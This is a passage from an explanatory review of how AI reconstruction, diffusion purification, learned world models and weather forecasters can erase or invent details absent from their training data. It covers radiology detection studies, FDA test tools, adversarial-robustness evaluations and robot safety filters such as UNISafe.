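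The fall in structural similarity, a standard score for how closely two images match, is less serious than it looks. Anchoring keeps measurement noise that the samplers would otherwise smooth away. Adding the same noisy readings to the true images lowered their score to 0.843, but most of that drop came from the empty background, and the score inside the brain stayed at 0.990. Still, choosing a method by this score alone would have meant rejecting anchoring, even though it found more tumours.

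All the scans were simulated. The researchers generated the MRI data from finished images, using the same *A* as in the reconstruction, which makes the problem easier than on a real scanner. If *A* is wrong, anchoring holds the image to the wrong values. In a test of photoacoustic imaging, which forms images from sound waves produced by light, errors in *A* about ten times as large as the noise made anchoring harmful for all three samplers. When the software underestimated the CT noise by 20%, the false-alarm rate rose to 13–18%.

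### Do radiologists miss more lesions?

*Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) describes a liver CT study by Jensen and co-authors. Three readers gave low-dose images reconstructed with AI an average quality score of 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for standard-dose images reconstructed with an older method. But they detected only 136 of 161 metastases (84.5%) in the AI images, compared with 159 (98.8%) in the standard-dose images. Because both the dose and the reconstruction method differed, the study can't show which caused the drop in detection.

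*Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions at standard-dose and reduced-dose* (Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of radiation dose from that of the reconstruction method. The researchers scanned 44 patients with known liver metastases three times in one session, at the standard dose and at about 54% and 36% of it. They reconstructed every scan with both deep learning and an older iterative method. At the standard dose, two radiologists between them found 83.0% of lesions with either method. At the lowest dose, they found 58.9% with deep learning and 57.8% with the older method. The lower dose therefore explains the loss better than the reconstruction method does.

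Detection fell most for lesions of 10 mm or less. The radiologists found 79.4% of these at the standard dose with the older method, but only 54.9% and 45.1% at the two lower doses with deep learning. The lowest-dose deep-learning images still had less visible noise than the standard-dose images (8.8 versus 11.2 Hounsfield units, the scale of CT brightness). The detection comparison somewhat favours the standard dose, because another radiologist used those scans, along with earlier and later ones, to decide which lesions were real.

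Other results are more encouraging. In *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection*, one of two readers found significantly more metastases with strong deep-learning reconstruction than with an iterative method. Software can make information already in a scan easier to see, though it can't add information about the patient. *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, which used artificial necks, found that dose had no consistent effect on detection with deep-learning or iterative reconstruction. Very low doses reduced detection with filtered back projection, an older and simpler method.

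In *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI* (2024), van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues used a detection program instead of radiologists, which let them test 306 patients. When scans used a quarter of the data, deep learning raised their structural similarity to the full scan from 0.68 to 0.78. The program's detection score was 1.58 on full scans, 1.29 on these faster scans without deep learning and 1.33 with it. The last two scores did not differ significantly, so the increase in similarity gave little or no benefit in detection.

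In one patient, the program found a lesion in the full scan but missed it in the reconstructed image. In another, it marked a lesion in the reconstructed image where the full scan showed none. A radiologist who compared 30 pairs of images agreed only weakly to moderately with the program about which had changed. The program was trained on full scans, so some of its errors may be due to unfamiliar texture rather than lost information.

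In a later study, *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI* (van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues, 2026), eight specialist radiologists read scans of 120 men, acquired at normal speed and simulated at three and six times that speed. They rated the image quality of the faster scans as equal to or slightly better than that of the normal ones. Their AUROC for significant cancer was 0.86 at normal speed, 0.82 at threefold speed and 0.80 at sixfold speed, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08).

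That doesn't rule out a loss. Only 25 of the men had significant cancer, and the 95% interval for the change at sixfold speed ran from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.12. When the radiologists also saw diffusion images, a second type of MRI that the researchers had not accelerated, the AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.85. The threefold scans are also a mild test of hallucination, because the researchers measured each line once instead of averaging three measurements, which adds noise but does not enlarge the null space.

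The systematic review *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* concludes that deep learning can speed up high-quality prostate imaging. It calls for prospective studies to determine the effect on diagnosis by checking the readings against tissue samples.

### What regulators ask manufacturers to test

In the United States, most imaging devices reach the market after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Delfino and colleagues, who work at the FDA but write in their own name, explain that many have a very general approved use, such as producing images of the whole body. Manufacturers support such a use with laboratory tests and overall judgements of image quality. They generally don't have to show how well doctors find a particular disease with the device, on the reasoning that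 clinical studies of every possible use would be too great a burden. A manufacturer that wants approval for a specific task must supply data on that task.

FDA's *Submission of Premarket Notifications for Magnetic Resonance Diagnostic Devices* (2023) recommends that manufacturers submit sample clinical images to show that an MRI system can produce images of diagnostic quality. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers may take another approach that meets the legal requirements. Good-looking samples are weak evidence that a reconstruction preserves lesions, because it can erase a lesion and still produce a good-looking image.

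For CT, FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* includes a test of how well reconstruction software preserves faint objects. Developers scan a water-like cylinder containing four discs, from 3 to 10 mm wide. A statistical program called a model observer then tries to distinguish images with a disc from images without one. If it does this as well on low-dose images made with the new software as on higher-dose images made with an older method, the result supports a claim that the software allows a lower dose.

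The cylinder's background is uniform, and FDA warns that a dose reduction established with such a cylinder doesn't transfer directly to clinical tasks. The test may also miss the most important failure here, a network drawing healthy anatomy over a lesion, because the cylinder contains no organs or vessels that could prompt it.

The model observer is in dispute. PEER, a group that supports public employees, has asked the FDA to remove the test from its catalogue (FDA, 2026). In its *Information Quality Act Request for Reconsideration* (2026), PEER calls the underlying method unfalsifiable and unreliable.

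FDA also offers a tool, sFRC, that looks for hallucinations directly. It compares small patches of an AI-restored image with the same patches of a reference image, and developers set its threshold using regions they know contain hallucinations. Because the tool needs a reference image, it works in a laboratory that has one but not for a patient who has had only the fast scan.

### What the finished image reveals

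Delfino and colleagues added an artificial lesion to a brain MRI and reconstructed the image from a quarter and then an eighth of the data, using both a conventional method and an AI. The lesion was visible in both reconstructions from a quarter of the data but in neither from an eighth, so the AI had not erased a lesion that the conventional method could recover. But at an eighth, the conventional image was obviously too poor to trust, while the AI image looked good enough for a diagnosis, so a reader couldn't tell from it that the data were inadequate. The AI image even had a lower pixel error than the conventional image from a quarter of the data, which still showed the lesion.

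A radiologist who has only the finished image can notice blur, streaks, heavy noise and impossible anatomy, but may be unable to tell that the software has replaced a lesion with ordinary-looking tissue. An invented finding can be just as convincing. Delfino and colleagues cite a 30-year-old man whose AI-reconstructed hip scan appeared to show cartilage damage that he did not have.

A radiologist who knows that software has enhanced the image, and how much data the scanner collected, can be more cautious about small or faint lesions. A map of how much sampled reconstructions differ could also mark doubtful areas, but it isn't yet reliable. In the MRI test by Tricard and colleagues, even with stochastic anchoring, 90% intervals contained the true brightness of only 59–84% of tumour pixels, depending on the sampler.

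A program with the raw measurements could check whether the image contradicts any well-measured component, but it could not check the null space, because a healthy image and a diseased one that differ only there fit the data equally well. To tell them apart, the hospital would need more measurements, from a slower scan, a higher dose or another type of image.

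## What does diffusion purification remove besides an attack?

The pull toward familiar images is an unwanted side effect in medical imaging, but security researchers use it deliberately to remove an attacker's changes before the image reaches a classifier.

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an input, often too small for people to notice, that an attacker chooses to make a model give a wrong answer. A common test uses the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), an undefended classifier correctly labelled 94.8% of normal images (its *clean accuracy*) and 0% of attacked images (its *robust accuracy*).

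The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the classifier on attacked images but often protects poorly against other kinds of attack. Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and passes every input through a generative model first. Early versions used denoising autoencoders or generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random codes into realistic images. Defense-GAN (2018) replaced the input with the closest image its generator could produce. PixelDefend, from the same year, used a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. In a later comparison, its accuracy was 95% on clean images but only 9% on attacked ones.

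### How DiffPure works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which first adds noise to the input:

*x*ₜ = √α · *x* + √(1 − α) · ε

Here *x* is the image, attacked or not, and ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1. The number α falls from 1 toward 0 as the chosen noise level *t* rises. DiffPure then runs a pretrained diffusion model backward from level *t* until no noise is left, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. SDEdit applies the same noising and backward run to a rough painting. The backward run also adds fresh noise, so the same input produces a slightly different image each time.

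On CIFAR-10, diffusion purification typically multiplies the image by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, on a scale where colour values run from −1 to 1. The attacker can shift each value by at most 0.06 on that scale, so the noise at any single pixel is usually much larger than the attack. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become steadily more alike as the noise increases.

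They still differ, though. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an attacker can shift all of them in a coordinated pattern. Anyone who knew the pattern could average over all the values, which would cut the noise from 0.32 to about 0.006, a tenth of the shift. The added noise therefore hides the attack only from a program that lacks the pattern. The diffusion model still has to remove the pattern by treating it as part of the noise.

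### Choosing the noise level

Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much removes content the classifier needs. In one test in *ADBM* (2024), raising the noise from 100 to 150 steps (out of 1,000) increased robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%. Lee and Kim (2023) found in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that beyond about 200 steps, robust accuracy falls too.

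Steering the output back toward the input during denoising can preserve more of the content, but it can also restore the attack. This happened when Lee and Kim tested such a method. With the strongest steering, clean accuracy rose from 87.7% to 93.8%, but robust accuracy dropped from 38.4% to 6.9%. Models that reproduce their input closely have the same problem. When Nie and colleagues used a variational autoencoder to purify photographs of faces, a classifier that looked for eyeglasses kept a clean accuracy of 99.4% but had a robust accuracy of zero, evidently because the autoencoder passed the attack through.

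In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise. Their method adds much more noise, then steers toward a random point near the input but not too close to it, and stops steering before the end of the backward run. With this early stop, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 59.5%, with a clean accuracy of 90.2%. When steering continued to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero.

### How the measured robustness fell

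In its first tests, DiffPure appeared to work better than adversarial training. To test a defence properly, researchers assume that the attacker knows how it works and can calculate how each pixel affects the final answer. For DiffPure, this calculation runs through dozens of denoising steps and needs a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues approximated it. Lee and Kim used a more accurate approximation and found much lower robustness. Later researchers did the calculation exactly by recomputing intermediate steps instead of storing them. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) combines this technique with repeated purification of each attacked image, which makes the result depend less on chance. The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the same maximum change per pixel.

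| Test of DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 46.8% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | 42.8% |

Most of these tests used about 500 images, so the small differences among the last three figures mean little. The fall from 70.6% is more important because it puts DiffPure well below adversarial training, which reached about 66% in Lee and Kim's comparison. Purification also weakened classifiers that already had adversarial training, lowering the robust accuracy of one from 69.0% to 58.2%.

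Newer defences have higher reported figures. TARO, the method of Wesego and Rooshenas, combines denoised versions of the image from several noise levels. It scored 88.6% in their main test, which again used an approximate calculation. In a fuller test on 128 images, one basic version scored 71.1%, and a version that had also learned what typical attacks look like scored 87.5%. Given what happened to DiffPure's first figure, 71.1% is probably the better guide to the basic method.

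### Does purification restore the clean image?

Nie and colleagues proved an upper limit on the distance between an image purified by DiffPure and the clean original. The limit equals the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with the noise level, so it is lowest at zero noise, when the purifier does nothing. Their own theory therefore doesn't establish the usual explanation of DiffPure, which is that it projects an attacked image back to the clean original or close to it.

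Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured how far attacked images were from their clean originals before and after purification. On CIFAR-10, purification increased the average distance from 1.08 to 3.64 and reduced structural similarity to the originals from 0.965 to 0.796. The same thing happened with other attacks, with ImageNet photographs, and with random noise in place of an attack.

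Much of this movement is unrelated to the attack. The purifier redraws fine detail in every image it receives, and when the researchers purified one clean image repeatedly, the results lay about 3.3 from their common centre. Purified images became more like clean images by a standard measure that compares whole collections, but this measure did not reliably predict which purifiers were more robust.

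If purification doesn't restore the clean image, something else must account for the protection. Yuezhang and Wei identify two sources, one of which is randomness. An attacker can only optimise a perturbation against certain random draws, and the defence will make others. Perturbations optimised for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08. When the attacker and the purifier used the same fixed random numbers, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 71.9% to 23.7%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had already argued that diffusion purifiers rely on randomness and lack a real ability to remove perturbations. Yuezhang and Wei report that its comparable test left robust accuracy at 16.8%.

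Researchers disagree about whether a test should fix the random numbers. A real attacker wouldn't know them in advance, so the extra protection they give is useful in practice. That protection is weaker against an attacker who can submit the same image many times and needs only one attempt to succeed.

The rest of the robustness comes from compression. With the random numbers fixed, purification shrank a cloud of slightly altered copies of an image from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. The cloud moved away from the clean image, but the copies ended up close together, so the attacker had less influence over the result. More compression went with more robustness. At 10 noise steps, the purifier shrank small differences to 55% of their size and robust accuracy was 0.1%, while at 150 steps it shrank them to 20% and robust accuracy was 35.3%.

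The compression comes from the score, which points toward the training data from all sides. In the thermometer example, this pull removed most of a departure across the diagonal but left one along it almost unchanged. Yuezhang and Wei measured a similar effect in real purifiers, which reduced changes that lead off the manifold and largely preserved changes along it.

So projection explains part of the effect, as long as it means moving toward familiar images in general and not toward the right one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from maps of how purifiers respond to small changes. It found that they usually smooth a perturbation into a consistent direction and seldom restore the classifier's original response. This account also suggests a weakness, since a change that resembles ordinary variation between images should survive.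 Wesego and Rooshenas tested smooth changes spread over large areas, which are closer to natural image variation, and DiffPure's robust accuracy was zero. (These changes did not have to stay within the usual limit per pixel, so the figure doesn't belong in the table above.)

### What happens to valid but unfamiliar inputs

A purifier can't distinguish between the reasons an input might depart from its training data. If two thermometers read (3,1), an attacker may have altered a true reading of (3,3), or one thermometer may be broken. The purifier moves the reading toward the diagonal in both cases, and if a thermometer is broken, this removes the only evidence of the fault.

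The closest to a direct test is by Du and colleagues, who purified 510 CIFAR-10 images with models trained on different collections. The classifier was trained to recognize all the objects, but one purifier was trained only on photographs of food. Without purification, the classifier labeled 95.1% of the images correctly. CINIC-10, in the table, combines CIFAR-10 with pictures from ImageNet.

| Purifier's training images | Clean accuracy, one purification | Clean accuracy, 50 purifications combined | Robust accuracy, 50 combined |
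|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.6% | 90.8% | 35.5% |
| CINIC-10 | 83.0% | 90.4% | 37.9% |
| Food photographs | 71.4% | 82.8% | 7.7% |

One purification with the food model lowered clean accuracy by 24 percentage points, compared with 13 for the matched model. The food model also gave far less protection. Most of the animals and vehicles still survived, probably because pictures of them share short-range structure with pictures of food. Shared structure is probably also why a model trained on bedrooms could restore faces.

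Combining 50 purifications recovered about 11 points for the food model, so many of its errors were random. An image might come back as a recognisable cat in most runs and as something else in a few. A system could use disagreement among runs as a warning. But if every run removes the same unfamiliar detail, the runs will agree and give no warning, just as the three thermometer models agreed about the faulty reading.

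Other measurements show what purification does to ordinary images:

- **Changed labels.** Nguyen and colleagues, in the *NADD* paper, call it a "purification error" when the noise carries an image into the region of another class and the model then completes it as a member of that class. Their illustration has two clusters of data, at 1 and −1, and a point that starts at 1 and comes back at −1. The output looks normal because it is a normal example of the wrong thing.
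- **Fine distinctions.** CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten. In one of the tests by Wesego and Rooshenas, versions of TARO lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 7 to 9 points on CIFAR-100.
- **Small details.** In a photograph of a panda, the diffusion model that DiffPure uses had trouble preserving a bamboo stick once the noise level reached 4, in a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. At 16 the panda itself was no longer recognisable. When Nie and colleagues purified faces at their most robust setting, the clean accuracy of the eyeglasses classifier was 93.8%, compared with 99.4% for the autoencoder that stopped no attacks. The figure doesn't reveal whether glasses had disappeared from some faces or appeared on others.

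Invented detail may be part of the protection. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) used trained image compressors as purifiers and attacked them with full knowledge of the defence. One compressor has a setting for how realistic its output should look, and raising it increased robust accuracy on ImageNet from 16.3% to 34.5%. Räber and colleagues suggest that plausible invented textures help to obscure the attacker's pattern. If so, inventing detail makes these compressors harder to attack but also makes their output less trustworthy as a record. HiFiC, another realistic compressor they tested, is the program that turned one legible telephone number into another.

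The evidence is thinner for rare classes and for objects that neither the purifier nor the classifier has seen. The accuracy figures above are averages over all test images, so they can hide a large loss in one class. If a rare class makes up 1% of the images and the purifier turns every one of them into something more common, this lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Diffusion purification is likely to remove some real features that are missing from the training data, because they lie off the data manifold, where purifiers shrink differences most. A faint lesion or a hairline crack is especially at risk, since it may be no stronger than the perturbations the purifier is supposed to remove. A large unfamiliar object should survive better, because moderate noise leaves its outline visible. These are inferences from how purifiers treat attacks and familiar images, so a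 hospital or factory would need to test them on its own rare cases.

Some departures survive purification, however. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure can't defend against changes in an image's colours, so an unfamiliar but genuine colour might also survive, though their experiments did not test this.

### Repairing or rejecting an input

Purification always produces an answer. A system can instead leave a suspicious input unclassified and send it to a person or a slower check.

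MagNet, a defence that Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen published in 2017, both detected and repaired suspicious inputs. It trained autoencoders on normal images and rejected any input that differed too much from its reconstruction. It could also reject an input if the classifier gave very different answers for the two. Otherwise, it classified a reconstruction in place of the input. The idea was that MagNet could easily detect large departures from normal images and safely repair small ones. Later that year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that an attacker who took both the detection and the repair into account could defeat it.

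The same combination would be harder to build with DiffPure. It moves even a clean image by about three units, while the attack measures only about one, so the length of the residual would be weak evidence of an attack.

Rejection may seem easier than repair, because a detector needn't work out the right answer. Florian Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that for adversarial perturbations it isn't much easier in principle. Suppose that a classifier with a detector accepts clean images and labels them correctly. Suppose also that, for any change of size up to ε, it either gives the right label or rejects the image. It is then possible to build a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes of size up to ε/2:

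1. Take an attacked image that lies within ε/2 of a clean one.
2. Search all the images within ε/2 of the attacked image for one that the detector accepts. The clean image is among them, so the search will succeed.
3. Return the label of the accepted image. This image lies within ε of the clean one, so the detector would have rejected it if its label were wrong.

The search would take far too long to run in practice, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable defence, but it is useful for checking claims about detectors. If a detector appears to stop nearly all attacks of some size, that implies a classifier more robust than any researchers have built, so there is reason to suspect that the test attacks were too weak.

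The theorem covers deliberate changes close to a clean image. It doesn't show that a new kind of animal or a broken thermometer is hard to detect, since nobody has optimised those inputs to escape detection. Rejecting such inputs has a clear advantage over repairing them, because they reach someone who can recognise them. But rejection also causes false alarms and delay. The delay is acceptable in a laboratory, where staff can set a sample aside for a second look, but not in a moving car.

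A system that repairs its inputs can still offer some of this protection if it keeps the originals, classifies both versions, and flags any input whose two labels differ. In tests by Du and colleagues, one DiffPure purification lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.1% to 88.8%, so this check would flag at least 6% of ordinary images. That may be acceptable where a person can review them.

If the system discards the original image after repair, it can't compare the two versions or purify the original again with different noise or a better model. Investigators who suspect an attack have no perturbation to examine. Engineers also lose the valid but unfamiliar images they would need to train a purifier that preserves such images.

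## Do learned simulators and forecasts miss dangers absent from their training data?

A purifier can keep the original image and compare it with the repaired one, but a forecasting model has nothing to compare its prediction with until the outcome is known. By then, a robot may already have acted on the prediction.

Engineers call a learned simulator of this kind a *world model*. It predicts what a system will observe next, given its actions, so a robot can test a plan before moving. Most work in three stages:

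1. An encoder compresses the current observation, such as a camera image, into a latent representation.
2. A dynamics model takes this representation and a proposed action, and predicts the next latent representation.
3. A decoder turns the prediction back into an image.

To look further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back into the second stage, producing a simulated future called a *rollout*. No new sensor data enter after the start, so an error in the first encoding affects every later prediction.

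### A maze with the wrong walls

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on about 20 million video frames from 200 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, navigation and arcade games. They kept ten more tasks out of the original training. They define "hallucination" as any output that looks plausible but differs from what really happens, and they distinguish three types by the stage at which the error arises.

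In *perceptual hallucination*, the encoder and decoder change the scene before the model predicts anything. Given a maze absent from the training data, the model can redraw it with the agent and goal in the right places but the walls of a training maze. The dynamics model then simulates movement through the wrong maze.

In *action-marginalized hallucination*, the prediction hardly depends on the action. The video may look realistic, but it doesn't show what the chosen action would do. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the actions among examples. If the prediction error rose by less than 10%, they counted the actions as ignored.

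*Scene-diverging hallucination* appears over several steps, when a rollout shows something impossible, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point. The researchers counted a rollout as divergent if it was no more accurate than repeating the last real frame.

### Three warning signals

Hansen and Wang also derived three signals from the model's own calculations, so none of them requires knowing the true outcome. The first is the *round-trip residual*. The program decodes a predicted latent representation *ẑ* into an image, encodes that image again, and measures the change:

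*u* = ‖*ẑ* − Encode(Decode(*ẑ*))‖

This dynamics model makes each prediction by removing noise in several steps. The second signal, *flow instability*, measures how much the estimate of the final answer still changes during the later steps. The third, *inter-seed variance*, measures how much predictions differ when the program repeats them from different random noise. All three signals also rise when a scene contains a lot of movement, so the researchers divided them by the typical amount of change between frames.

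On 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, each signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with prediction error. The signals identified divergent rollouts with an AUROC of 92–94%, but the amount of movement alone reached 92.7%, slightly higher than the round-trip residual. The signals had a larger advantage over movement in detecting ignored actions, at 87–89% compared with 80%.

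These results come from tasks the model had trained on. The next table compares ten of those tasks with the ten unseen ones. A 20-decibel gap in reconstruction accuracy means roughly a hundredfold difference in squared error.

| Average result | Ten training tasks | Ten unseen tasks | Unseen tasks after training on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction accuracy | 37.7 dB | 17.4 dB | 37.9 dB |
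| Rollout accuracy compared with repeating the last frame | +3.0 dB | −12.4 dB | +4.0 dB |
| Round-trip residual | 1.3 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

On average, the round-trip residual was about three times as large on unseen tasks, so it does respond to unfamiliar scenes. But it may miss a projection that is internally consistent. In the thermometer example, the faulty reading (3,1) has the code 2 and produces the output (2,2), which also has the code 2, so the round-trip residual is zero. The average of two copies of any number is that number, so the residual is zero for every code and the check could never flag an input to this model.

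The maze has the same problem. If the encoder has replaced its walls with those of a training maze, the code describes an ordinary training maze and should change little in the round trip. Hansen and Wang did not test the signal on such cases separately, and an average over ten tasks can't show how many of them it misses. Comparing the first camera frame with its reconstruction would reveal the wrong walls, because that frame is a real observation. This check doesn't work for a predicted frame, because there is no observation yet to compare it with.

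### What new data changed

Hansen and Wang argue that all three types of hallucination come mainly from gaps in the training data. In their original data, 26% of the frames came from the 20 largest tasks and 0.7% from the 20 smallest. Sampling every task equally made rollouts 0.88 decibels more accurate on the training tasks but made almost no difference on the unseen tasks.

Training the model further on recordings of 50 runs of each unseen task helped much more. Retraining only the dynamics model left the reconstructions as poor as before, so the encoder and decoder needed the new data too. A ready-made encoder and decoder, trained on a far larger collection of video, reconstructed the unseen tasks as accurately as the familiar ones without retraining.

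The kind of data also mattered. The researchers used the world model to plan actions and scored the results from 0 to 1.

| New recordings | Reconstruction accuracy on unseen tasks | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 dB | 0.276 |
| No actions taken | 34.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.8 dB | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen to raise the round-trip residual | 36.1 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert program | 35.9 dB | 0.362 |
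| Human players | 37.1 dB | 0.362 |
| All of these | 37.9 dB | 0.390 |

Recordings in which nothing acted made the images far more accurate but lowered the planning score, so accurate reconstructions are poor evidence that a model predicts the effects of actions well. (The scores come from only three attempts per task, so small differences may be due to chance.)

This remedy requires someone to visit the unfamiliar situations and record them. That is easy in a simulated maze, but a robot can't safely record 50 examples of every way it might cause an accident.

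### The car that jumped out of danger

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, studied robot safety systems that rely on a world model whose training data lacks some dangers. A *safety filter* checks each action that an operator or control program proposes and replaces any that would lead to a failure.

The filter starts with a classifier, trained on labelled examples, that gives each latent representation *z* a margin ℓ(*z*). The margin is negative if *z* represents a failure, such as a toppled block. The filter also needs to know whether a failure is still avoidable. It therefore learns a value *V*(*z*), the lowest margin that the robot will encounter if it takes the best available actions. Leaving out a discount for distant events, the formula is

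*V*(*z*) = min{ℓ(*z*), maxₐ *V*(*z*′)},

where *z*′ is the world model's prediction after action *a*. If the best path has margins of 3, 1 and 2, the value is 1. If every path includes a failure, the value is negative. During operation, the filter allows an action if *V*(*z*′) is above a small threshold. Otherwise it substitutes the action that best preserves safety.

The filter can therefore be only as good as the prediction *z*′. In one demonstration, a simulated car had to avoid two regions, but the world model's training data didn't show what happens when the car enters one of them. When the researchers simulated steering into that region, the predicted images showed the car jumping out of it to a safe place. The classifier could correctly label that predicted state as safe, and the filter would then allow an action that leads to failure.

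Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, adds a second reason to reject an action, which is that the prediction may be unreliable. It trains an ensemble of small networks alongside the world model. Each network receives the current latent representation and the action, and predicts the next representation as a bell curve. The method measures their disagreement as

*u* = *H*(average of the predictions) − average of *H*(each prediction),

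where *H* is a form of entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict the same wide bell curve because the outcome is partly random, the two terms are equal and *u* is zero. If two networks confidently predict very different outcomes, *u* approaches log 2, or about 0.69. The measure thus separates randomness in the world from a lack of training data. UNISafe treats any step with *u* above a threshold ε as a failure, even when the predicted state looks safe.

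To test this, the researchers trained a world model on 1,000 safe drives that never entered the forbidden region. They compared UNISafe with filters that estimate how common a latent representation is in the training data, alone or together with the action.

| Basis of the filter's warning | Safe states judged safe | Unsafe states judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| How common the latent state is | 99% | 56% |
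| How common the latent state and action are together | 98% | 87% |
| Disagreement in the ensemble | 93% | 95% |

The last column is the paper's "true negative rate". Loosening the threshold lowers it, so the "negatives" must be the unsafe states. A detector given only the predicted state misses 44% of them, probably because the world model has already replaced the dangerous state with a familiar one. Including the action helps because the training data contain few or no examples of that action in that position, so the step is still unusual.

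### What a conformal threshold guarantees

UNISafe sets the threshold ε by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses familiar examples held back from training.

Suppose engineers have 99 such recordings of the robot and will accept a false alarm on 5% of familiar runs. They give each recording a score, such as the 95th percentile of *u* over its steps, then sort the scores and use the 95th smallest as ε. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so the chance that it exceeds ε is at most 5%. They score whole runs because the calculation is only valid for interchangeable examples, and the steps within a run depend on each other.

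This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the ensemble. If the networks' disagreement were pure noise, the threshold would still produce false alarms at the guaranteed rate, but it would detect almost nothing. No threshold based on normal examples alone limits the rate of missed dangers. The guarantee may also weaken in use, because a filter that overrides actions can lead the robot into situations that are rare in the calibration recordings.

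When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold ε by 0.3 in the car test, the share of unsafe states that the filter detected fell from 95% to 43%.

### Pulling blocks from a stack

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The researchers ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions. The ordinary filter used the same world model and failure labels as UNISafe but had no measure of uncertainty.

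| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a measure that also counts randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary filter, but left more tasks unfinished and overrode five times as many actions. The version that also counted randomness failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. A factory might accept that many unfinished tasks if a dropped block were dangerous, but otherwise the standard version looks better.

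Seo and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on the game Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower without knocking it down. They replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The failure rate was 82% with the ordinary filter and 8% with UNISafe. They published the work at the Conference on Robot Learning in September 2025.

UNISafe still failed in one in five simulated attempts, and the researchers don't claim to guarantee safety. They assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing visually unfamiliar appears while it is working. The second assumption matters because all the networks in the ensemble get their input from the same encoder. If the encoder turned an unfamiliar scene into the code for a familiar one, as with the maze, the networks would probably agree with each other, as the three thermometer models did about the faulty reading.

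### Surprise after the event

After a robot acts, a program can compare the prediction with what the sensors record. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues measure how far a new observation shifts the latent representation from what the model predicted. In simulated driving and navigation, this "surprise" rose as they added noise to the sensor data. When some of a robot's sensors failed, their method ignored the ones that caused the most surprise, which preserved performance better than the alternatives they tested.

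The tests used corrupted sensors and did not include new hazards. When a robot has only one sensor, the method discards a badly corrupted observation and relies on the world model's prediction instead. If the observation were strange because something new had appeared on the road, the method would, by design, replace a real danger with a familiar scene. A system could use the signal that flags such observations to slow down or call for help, but it comes too late to prevent the first wrong action.

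### Forecasting storms stronger than any in training

AI weather models are similar to world models but usually don't take actions as input. They predict the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead from its current state, then repeat the step to forecast several days ahead. They learn mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. A storm more severe than any in that record is a good test of whether a model can forecast conditions outside the range of its training data.

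Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deliberately withheld strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They trained versions of the model on data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Storms with lower central pressure are stronger, so this removed almost all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale. It also removed a quarter of the data, so they trained a control version with the same number of samples removed at random but all the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

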